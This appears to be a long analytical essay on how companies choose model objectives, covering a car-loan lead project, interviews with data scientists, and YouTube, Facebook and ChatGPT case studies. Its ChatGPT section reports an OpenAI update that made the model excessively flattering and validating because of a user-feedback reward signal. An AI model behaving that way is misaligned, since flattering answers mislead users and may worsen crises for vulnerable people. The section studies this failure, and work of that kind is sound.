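The most detailed account is *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019). One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. (A later paper gives the length of the fieldwork as eighteen months, but the method section gives six.) They describe a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

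CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval processes, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

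The dealers' past decisions were the natural target variable. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they couldn't match anyone without those records and urged the business team to start collecting them. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with existing data.

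They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. Federal law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent, since CarCorp didn't make loans. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, so the new task was to predict the range for everyone else. But CarCorp's sources used different ranges, so one might use 476–525 and another 451–500, and a model can't learn to sort people into classes that overlap.

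The business analysts suggested a way round this. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the model only had to predict whether a person was above or below 500. Ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 could now go into the same class. But the range 476–525 included scores on both sides of 500, and many leads fell in it. The project's data scientist tried several ways to separate the leads above 500 from those below, and at best did slightly better than chance. Free tax data for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't find out whether it would help without paying first, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

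Passi and Barocas point out that the two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 480, and one dealer often finances people like her. The matching model would send her details to that dealer, but the 500 cut-off would discard them. Suppose a man has a score of 520, but dealers usually turn down people from his district. A model trained on dealers' decisions would learn to pass him over, whereas the cut-off would put him forward. Which version is fairer depends on whether it matters more to widen each person's chances of a loan or to avoid repeating dealers' prejudices. The team never explicitly debated this. Passi and Barocas conclude that people negotiate such formulations, which are "rarely worked out with explicit normative considerations in mind."

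The team questioned the target repeatedly, distrusted its own data and didn't pretend that the model worked. But its questions were about what CarCorp could measure, afford and predict. Borrowers' interests entered only as a legal limit on access to credit records, which protected their privacy but also pushed the team towards a crude cut-off that would have shut many of them out.

The researchers chose this project because reformulation was especially visible in it, though they saw something similar in several other projects at the company. A project whose first target worked would have given them less to describe. They also interviewed the project manager and the business analyst in November, apparently after the project had stopped, so hindsight may have shaped those accounts. Since CarCorp never reached a launch, we can't know whether someone would have raised fairness before one.

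### Choosing targets in education and health care

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. *Bricolage* is French for making do with whatever materials are to hand. The interviews took place in late 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Participants described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one.

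One participant, a researcher, wanted to predict complications of diabetes and, following earlier papers, first chose a cardiovascular outcome as the target. That outcome was hard to predict from the available biomarkers (biological measurements such as blood test results), so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to them. Some of the biomarkers were so close to the definition of the kidney outcome that the model may have been restating its inputs rather than forecasting. How hard heart disease is to predict has no bearing on how much it matters to patients.

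The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. The defence is reasonable as long as nobody copies the target into a clinical tool because a published paper used it. But the researcher had chosen the original cardiovascular outcome because published papers used it.

Guerdan and colleagues found that participants judged a target variable by five criteria. *Validity* is whether the target captures the concept they mean to measure. For example, the cost of a patient's care may not capture the patient's need for it. *Predictability* is how closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. *Simplicity* is how easily the team can explain and maintain the model, and *portability* is how well the definition carries over to another hospital or school district. *Resources* are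 the money, time and data that the target requires.

When a target fell short, participants revised it in one of five ways:

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from earlier work | Predicting whether university applicants will earn a grade average above 3.0, as other admissions teams had done |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Comparing grades with test scores to measure "academic work ethic" |
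| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney function instead of heart disease |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better but scarcer one | Estimating reading ability from an early online lesson, then checking against the few available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition in small steps | Revising the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times with the help of vets |

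The data scientist measured work ethic by predicting each student's grades from their test scores and assuming that students whose grades fell short had a poor work ethic. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5. A student who spends every evening caring for a sick parent could get the same score as one who never studies. The data scientist checked the measure and found that it closely matched which students stayed on and graduated. While teaching a first-year class, the data scientist also noticed that students with poor predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The copying is some evidence that the measure reflects work ethic. The match with graduation is weaker evidence, because caring for a parent can also make a student drop out.

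Participants were more willing to compromise on validity than on predictive performance, for which several had fixed minimums. One required an AU-ROC of at least 0.7. AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people compromise less on performance because it is a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. In several projects, they saw teams relax their standard of validity from one revision to the next to gain accuracy or simplicity, which they call *standard erosion*.

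Some participants clearly thought about the people affected, although none of the five criteria is the effect on society. The developer of a maths tutoring platform wouldn't recommend extra tests, which would have improved the data, because they would take learning time away from pupils. Another data scientist abandoned a model for flagging coeliac disease after realising that it had learned from patients who already looked ill to their doctors, whereas the clinic would use it on everyone. A third built an essay-scoring tool around the field's most prominent accuracy measure and found that the tool almost never gave the top mark. Some students will make 30 or even 60 attempts to get a perfect score, so the team switched to a measure that left them some chance of getting one.

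The interviewers asked how people picked a target and knew it was the right one. They didn't ask directly what the target might do to society, so the lack of a sixth criterion covering social effects may partly reflect the questions. They also recruited from their own professional networks and required relevant training or experience, so less experienced data scientists might take less care than those interviewed. Even a random sample of fifteen would be weak evidence of how common a practice is. If 18% of all data scientists routinely assessed social effects, a random fifteen would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The interviews are much better evidence of how a target changes during a project.

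### Value judgements in an optimization problem

A team that never discusses ethics still makes ethical choices when it sets up an optimization problem. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) look for these choices in the objective, the decisions the optimizer may vary, and the constraints that rule some decisions out.

They compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies can maximise profit, subject to a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access, subject to a budget. If the contract requires ten buses a day on a route that loses money, the company will run only ten, because a constraint gives no incentive to exceed it, whereas an agency that can afford fifteen will run fifteen. The boundaries that Kloumann and Tygert prefer to a single score have the same weakness.

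Choosing which decisions a system will consider also takes judgement. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses models that predict whether an arrested person, if released before trial, will commit a crime or miss a court date. In a simple version, a judge uses the prediction to choose between release, bail and detention. The judge could also offer text-message reminders, transport to court or money for childcare, but a system built around three options leaves these out, however accurate its predictions. It may also leave out the defendant's well-being, or whether a child depends on them, which a judge might otherwise consider. Researchers call this narrowing of a broad goal to a few measured outcomes *omitted payoff bias*. CarCorp's models were also limited in the decisions they covered, since they could affect which dealers saw a borrower's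 details but not the interest rate the borrower would pay.

Designers can leave a value out of an objective carelessly or deliberately. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was deliberate if the designers knew about the conditions and careless if they didn't. As with Korinek and Balwit's Mark, the formula is the same either way, so outsiders need interviews or internal records to tell which it was.

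Laufer and colleagues also object to justifying a decision by calling it "optimal". Any decision can be optimal given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options, so the justification has to come from the reasons for choosing that objective and those options.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, conclude that these choices are political and belong to stakeholders rather than technicians. They draw on fifteen years of applied work in government, but they are arguing for a position, not reporting how teams behave. CarCorp's project suggests that involving stakeholders would be difficult in practice. The target changed several times, once because business partners had defined their credit ranges differently. To have a real say, borrowers or their representatives would have needed to follow the project closely enough to notice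 when a technical fix changed who could get a loan.

### What influential research papers discuss

Data scientists often borrow targets and measures from published research, so it matters what researchers write about. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Only 15 of the papers explained how the work connected to a societal need, and only one discussed its potential for harm. The papers more often justified their work by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty.

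Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that the papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and that the coders read each one's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. Their agreement on which values a paper expressed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agree about 80% of the time.

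These counts fairly describe what influential papers contained, but they are only indirect evidence about products. Many machine learning papers present general methods, such as a faster way to train a model, and don't set the objective of any particular system. Researchers may also consider possible harms but leave them out of the paper. Methods that other researchers can reuse tend to get more citations, so the most cited papers may contain less about society than the rest.

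The sample also ends before conferences changed their rules. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports that NeurIPS has since begun requiring papers to discuss their broader impact, including negative consequences, and that ICML and other conferences have followed with similar requirements. It also reports that there are still no well-established processes for dealing with downstream harms.

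Repeating the count now would partly measure compliance with these rules. For example, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answers a checklist question about societal impact by stating that the work, an analysis of benchmarks, has no obvious or direct links to potential harms. That may well be true, but a coder who only checked whether the paper addressed the question couldn't tell how much thought went into the answer.

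*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), a newer and much larger study, measured the percentage of each paper's text with a societal orientation in 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. That percentage could rise because more papers deal with medicine or misinformation, even if no more researchers examine the harm their own methods might do. The data also lacked the conclusions of 35% of the papers, and a conclusion is one of the places where researchers might discuss harm. The study therefore doesn't update the figures of 15 and 1.

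### How large platforms examine their metrics

The best case against the scrutiny claim comes from companies with millions of users, which can test an objective in ways that CarCorp or a hospital can't. Their staff often use a single metric, the *overall evaluation criterion*, to decide whether a product change in an A/B test has succeeded. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a tutorial, describes it as a measure of user behaviour, such as clicks or sessions per user, that developers assume correlates with the quality of the service. Specialists have studied for years how to choose such metrics and whether that assumption holds.

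*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last three days to three months, but companies care about results over quarters or years. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking formula will affect the number of daily users six months later.

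The simplest way to estimate the long-run effect on a metric is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, by day 7 it has reached 1 − 2^(−7/30), or about 15%, of its final size. A rise of 0.3% on day 7 would therefore imply an eventual rise of about 2%. Participants generally preferred simple estimates like this to elaborate statistical models, partly because managers stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

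Companies also check whether short tests give misleading results. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. At Netflix, researchers compared results at two weeks and two months for 200 A/B tests, and the launch decision would have been the same in 95% of them. Longer tests do sometimes reverse the result, particularly when a change affects the quality of what people see. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users less relevant search results. They spent more effort refining their searches, which looks like engagement, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

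This is an insiders' account, since most of the authors work or have worked for online platforms. They drafted their propositions before the workshop, and companies choose which experiments to publish. But the authors support many of the propositions with published results, including cases in which a company's usual metric had been misleading. These results are good evidence that the companies keep checking their metrics after choosing them.

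However, platforms mostly direct this scrutiny at the future of their own business. Sigerson and colleagues report universal agreement that platforms prioritise long-term *business* outcomes. Bing's test revealed a harm to users because it made them come back less often. If a change to a feed keeps people up late and this leads them to open it more often, the change will count as a success under the same method.

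The experts said that launch decisions often depend on judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture. On that basis, some managers may reject a profitable change that is bad for public debate. The workshop was about forecasting a metric, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

The scrutiny claim is therefore wrong if it means that developers give their objectives little thought. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that developers examine an objective closely for accuracy, cost and commercial results but seldom for effects on people that those measures miss. CarCorp's project is a clear example. The interviews in education and health care fit less well, because several participants did consider how their tools would affect pupils or patients. The platforms' methods are consistent with the narrower claim but don't prove it, since a company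 could review social effects outside its experiments. None of this evidence can establish what proportion of objectives get a serious social review.

No single person at CarCorp chose the final target. Dealers did not share their decisions, the law restricted access to credit scores, business analysts proposed the cut-off, and a data scientist tried to make it work. Reviewers at the start of the project would have examined a plan to match borrowers with willing dealers, and could have approved it before anyone suggested discarding everyone with a credit score below 500.

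## Developers' records: YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT

Unlike CarCorp, which stopped its project before the model affected any borrowers, YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI released their models to hundreds of millions of people. We have an unusually full record of what their staff intended, tested and noticed afterwards, from company blogs, research papers, leaked memos and employees who talked to reporters, often anonymously. These sources sometimes conflict, in a few cases about whether staff foresaw the problems.

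### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommender is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch. In early 2011 its engineers measured success by views and trained the system to maximise clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who was then taking charge of search and recommendations, said in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that views surged but viewers hopped quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch, get a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try three more videos like it, and the system would count all four views as successes.

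On 15 March 2012, after much data analysis and many meetings, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow worried until he saw that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. He told Businessworld that YouTube had purposely reduced views, which the whole company had been working to increase.

YouTube gave its reasons in a blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012). It reasoned that if people watch more, they are happier with what they have found and its partners can earn more. It also noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube plenty of room to grow. The new objective credited a video for what people watched later in the same session as well as for its own minutes, so the company advised creators against padding their videos or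 cutting them short. Later that year, after experiments that it summed up as "less clicking, more watching," YouTube began to rank search results by watch time too.

### Estimating watch time from clicks

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how the system worked in 2016. One neural network selects candidate videos, and a second one ranks them. The engineers explain that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish, so they ranked mainly by expected watch time per *impression* (each time the site shows someone a video).

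They got this estimate by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a viewer will click. For *N* impressions and *k* clicks, the ordinary method learns the odds of a click, *k*/(*N* − *k*). YouTube's version gives every clicked impression a weight equal to its watch time, and every unclicked impression a weight of 1. The blogger srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, works through the derivation. If the weights are in minutes, a five-minute view counts as much as five clicks, so the model learns

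odds = total minutes watched / (*N* − *k*)

The true average is total minutes watched divided by *N*. People ignore most of what a site offers them, so *N* − *k* is close to *N* and the two numbers nearly agree. Here are invented figures for three videos with 1,000 impressions each:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | True average per impression | Odds the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
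| Match footage | 20 | 5 | 0.100 | 100/980 = 0.102 |
| Misleading thumbnail | 60 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 30/940 = 0.032 |
| Popular short clip | 200 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 100/800 = 0.125 |

The misleading video gets three times as many clicks as the match footage but less than a third of its score under the learned odds. The method still slightly favours clicks, because the odds are 1/(1 − *p*) times the true average, where *p* is the share of impressions that lead to a click. The excess is 2% for the match footage and 25% for the short clip, so the clip ranks higher although people spend the same time on both.

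The engineers also took the same number of training examples from every user, so that a small group of heavy viewers couldn't dominate what the candidate model learned. This guards against one form of the unequal influence that D'Ignazi and colleagues found in popularity rankings, though the engineers valued it because it improved their live metrics.

YouTube's engineers relied on A/B tests for the final decision on any change, measuring clicks, watch time and other kinds of engagement. They already had survey answers and thumbs-up ratings, but they trained the model that selects candidate videos on completed views because these were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also chose targets partly based on how much data was available.

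The YouTube engineers' paper deals with clickbait but not with misinformation or political extremism. The omission is weak evidence about what YouTube considered, although the Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2019, treats it as telling. Product staff chose the metric, and the engineers raised it. When someone at a conference asked Covington how they decided what to aim for, he replied, "It's kind of a product decision." A technical paper would not record the product staff's deliberations.

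### What YouTube noticed and changed

YouTube set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees and found that misinformation and extremism had rarely come up before the US election that autumn. A former senior manager said staff had been absorbed in hitting their targets.

Some people had raised the problem, though. Before leaving Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos that nearly broke its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube turned him down but adopted a similar policy in January 2019.

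Goodrow's own history, published by YouTube as *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), dates the company's concern much earlier. YouTube began keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011, and demoted sensational tabloid videos from 2015. Both accounts could be true if YouTube acted on some kinds of video and resisted acting on others. Over two and a half months, demoting the tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% compared with having no limits.

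Goodrow also concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", since he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so another model predicts everyone else's ratings, and staff test it on answers that weren't used to train it. The predicted ratings make up for the shortage of survey answers, which had led the engineers to train on completed views.

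A survey can show that a viewer regrets the time they spent watching, but it can't detect a false belief that the viewer is glad to have picked up. Goodrow points out that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore trains classifiers on the judgements of human evaluators, and demotes videos that the classifiers identify as "borderline". Goodrow reports that when this began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. If the figure is right, the recommender had been responsible for much of that viewing, though the figure doesn't measure what the viewers had come to believe.

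Accounts differ on how much the company stood to lose by acting. Goodrow writes that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average. According to the Daily Herald article, an employee who put videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into one category found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Both could be true, since Goodrow's figure is an average across all borderline videos and the employee's is a total for one political category, which a few very popular channels could account for.

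One decision at Google counts against the scrutiny claim. In October 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, proposed paying creators based on how much people watched their videos, even those without advertisements. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, rejected the proposal. Two people familiar with the exchange said he was partly worried about filter bubbles, in which a service keeps showing people what they already believe. Another said the scheme would have made payments too complicated. If the first explanation is right, an executive considered a social effect before launch and stopped a project engineers had worked on for at least a year.

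### Facebook's score for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. He told publishers to expect less traffic, but did not say how much weight each signal would have in the ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found passive viewing to be worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

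Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported a second motive from internal documents they reviewed for the Wall Street Journal, which was staff's fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The two motives need not conflict. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

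The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from October 2021, gives the weights for early 2018. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, meaning one of at least five different words or so, earned 30. Two long comments were therefore worth as much as 60 likes, whether they were friendly or furious. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.3 when the people were strangers, but that still made a stranger's long comment worth 9. (The two reports disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for one, while Hagey and Horwitz list values of 5 and 30.)

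Facebook built the first version of the scale in just over a month. In a December 2017 note, staff asked how they could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. The weights thus reflected partly what users valued and partly what would get them to post again. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the scale at various strengths.

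This was much more research than CarCorp did, but it did not cover what people said to one another. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document mentions no survey questions about the content of posts or comments. People who say they value a friend's comment more than a like are probably not thinking of insults. Facebook also did not always follow the survey closely. Many respondents put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text counted as much as a reaction.

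The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) found that Facebook began giving emoji reactions a weight of 5, against 1 for a like, in 2017. Staff reasoned that reactions signal a stronger emotional response because choosing an emoji takes an extra step. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." The weight stayed at 5 until 2018, but the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more" than likes.

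### What Facebook's staff found afterwards

The change worked by the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a staff note from November 2019 reported that time spent looking at the feed had risen.

In repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in blaming the new formula. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments,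 and that the same was true of other popular publishers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), outsiders had published similar concerns by 2019, when a report found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

Political parties in Europe also complained. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for a shift in its posts, which the team estimated had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The parties had good reason to blame someone else for their own attacks, and the dispute over Catalan independence in late 2017 could have embittered Spanish politics under any ranking formula. The parties' statements are still useful evidence of a collective effect that an A/B test would miss, because a party writes the same posts for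 the control group as for everyone else.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that the "angry" reaction was much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. It was also rare. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points each, the angry clicks would be worth about 2 billion points and the love clicks 55 billion, compared with 63 billion for likes at 1 point each. Angry clicks therefore added little to the total, but their extra weight mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts. Long comments may have helped those posts more, since each was worth six angry clicks.

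Facebook changed the weights in stages:

| Period | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third change took a long time. In July 2019 staff began to circulate a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero, but the company dropped a worldwide version of it at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, meaning a reluctance to value some emotions more than others. The worry was defensible, since another employee had argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Once staff had decided to cut the weight of the angry reaction and were choosing between 0 and 0.5, they asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable".

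After Facebook cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before, so the trade-off Facebook had feared did not occur in this case. But Facebook also raised the weights on "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments in the same round of changes, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. The finding is also about what people saw, and doesn't show whether their moods or opinions changed.

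Another problem came from how two components interacted. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that a post's score had no upper limit. Most posts scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion. When a classifier judged a post harmful, Facebook could halve its score. Halving a score of 400 would move a post well down the feed, but a post that scored a billion would still come first after halving, however accurate the classifier was.

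### When engagement was at stake

Facebook responded faster when the formula reduced use of its app. In April 2018 it found that reliance on MSI was reducing daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September it had chosen eleven countries for a mixture of MSI and recommended video. By contrast, more than a year passed between the first proposal to cut the angry weight and the change itself. The first case was easier, because a fall in daily users is easy to measure and nobody disputes that the company should care about it.

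One part of the formula, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. In her memo on the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg had the power to change the objective, but he would act on a harm it didn't measure only if doing so didn't materially reduce MSI.

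Facebook did measure social effects in some experiments. In an undated plan to weaken the same boost in countries at high risk of violence or unrest, staff proposed tracking inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and visits. The plan covered all topics because the classifier for political posts missed many of them in those countries. A colleague asked in the comments whether the evidence came only from the United States.

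The company rejected the Journal's interpretation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Hagey and Horwitz had made a narrower claim, that staff thought the change rewarded outrage, and Stone's reply is fair only as an answer to a claim about the origin of polarization. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization, and that Facebook employed a team to track down and limit such problems. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to staff.

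### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, to improve its personality, its use of memory and the freshness of its data. A week later, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

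Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The total reward is the main signal plus *w* times the user signal.

| Answer | Main signal | User signal | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

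The totals are equal when *w* is one third, and above that the flattering answer scores higher. Suppose two separate changes each add 0.2 to *w*. Engineers who tested either change alone would see the candid answer score higher, and would find the problem only by testing both together. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. Training also magnifies a small difference in score, because it repeatedly makes the higher-rated answer more likely.

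Before launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the company's word for excessive flattery and agreement, although OpenAI's published rules already discouraged it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model. Complaints began at once. On Sunday the company changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

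In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer view might not have helped much, because flattery, like late-night viewing on YouTube, can bring people back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that April, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that the version later released, known internally as HH, did best on this measure too.

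The newspaper's account conflicts with OpenAI's on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had named the problem before launch, and OpenAI's description of vague unease understates what it knew. The accounts may conflict because they differ on what counts as a formal flag, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages.

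Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company now restored. OpenAI called that version more balanced, which it may have been compared with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to build tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to expert testers' opinions. These promises address a weakness that all three companies shared. Zunger at YouTube, the Facebook employee who warned about controversial posts, and OpenAI's Model Behavior team each identified a risk but could not stop the product. Under the new policy,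 managers still decide whether a tester's concern is serious enough to block a launch.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises the update or its predecessors caused, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, some of whom would have become ill that year anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample that 0.07% of its users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It took that sample after releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm done in April either.

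The company had some warning from an earlier study. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users, and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed to act on, and the company didn't take up the idea for months. Controlled tests of flattering assistants provide better evidence of cause and effect.

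In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That may be true of most of them, but someone who returns for constant reassurance adds as much to the count of daily users as someone who returns for help with spreadsheets.

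### A reward for goblins

A year after the flattery episode, OpenAI traced the source of another trait, its GPT-5 models' habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

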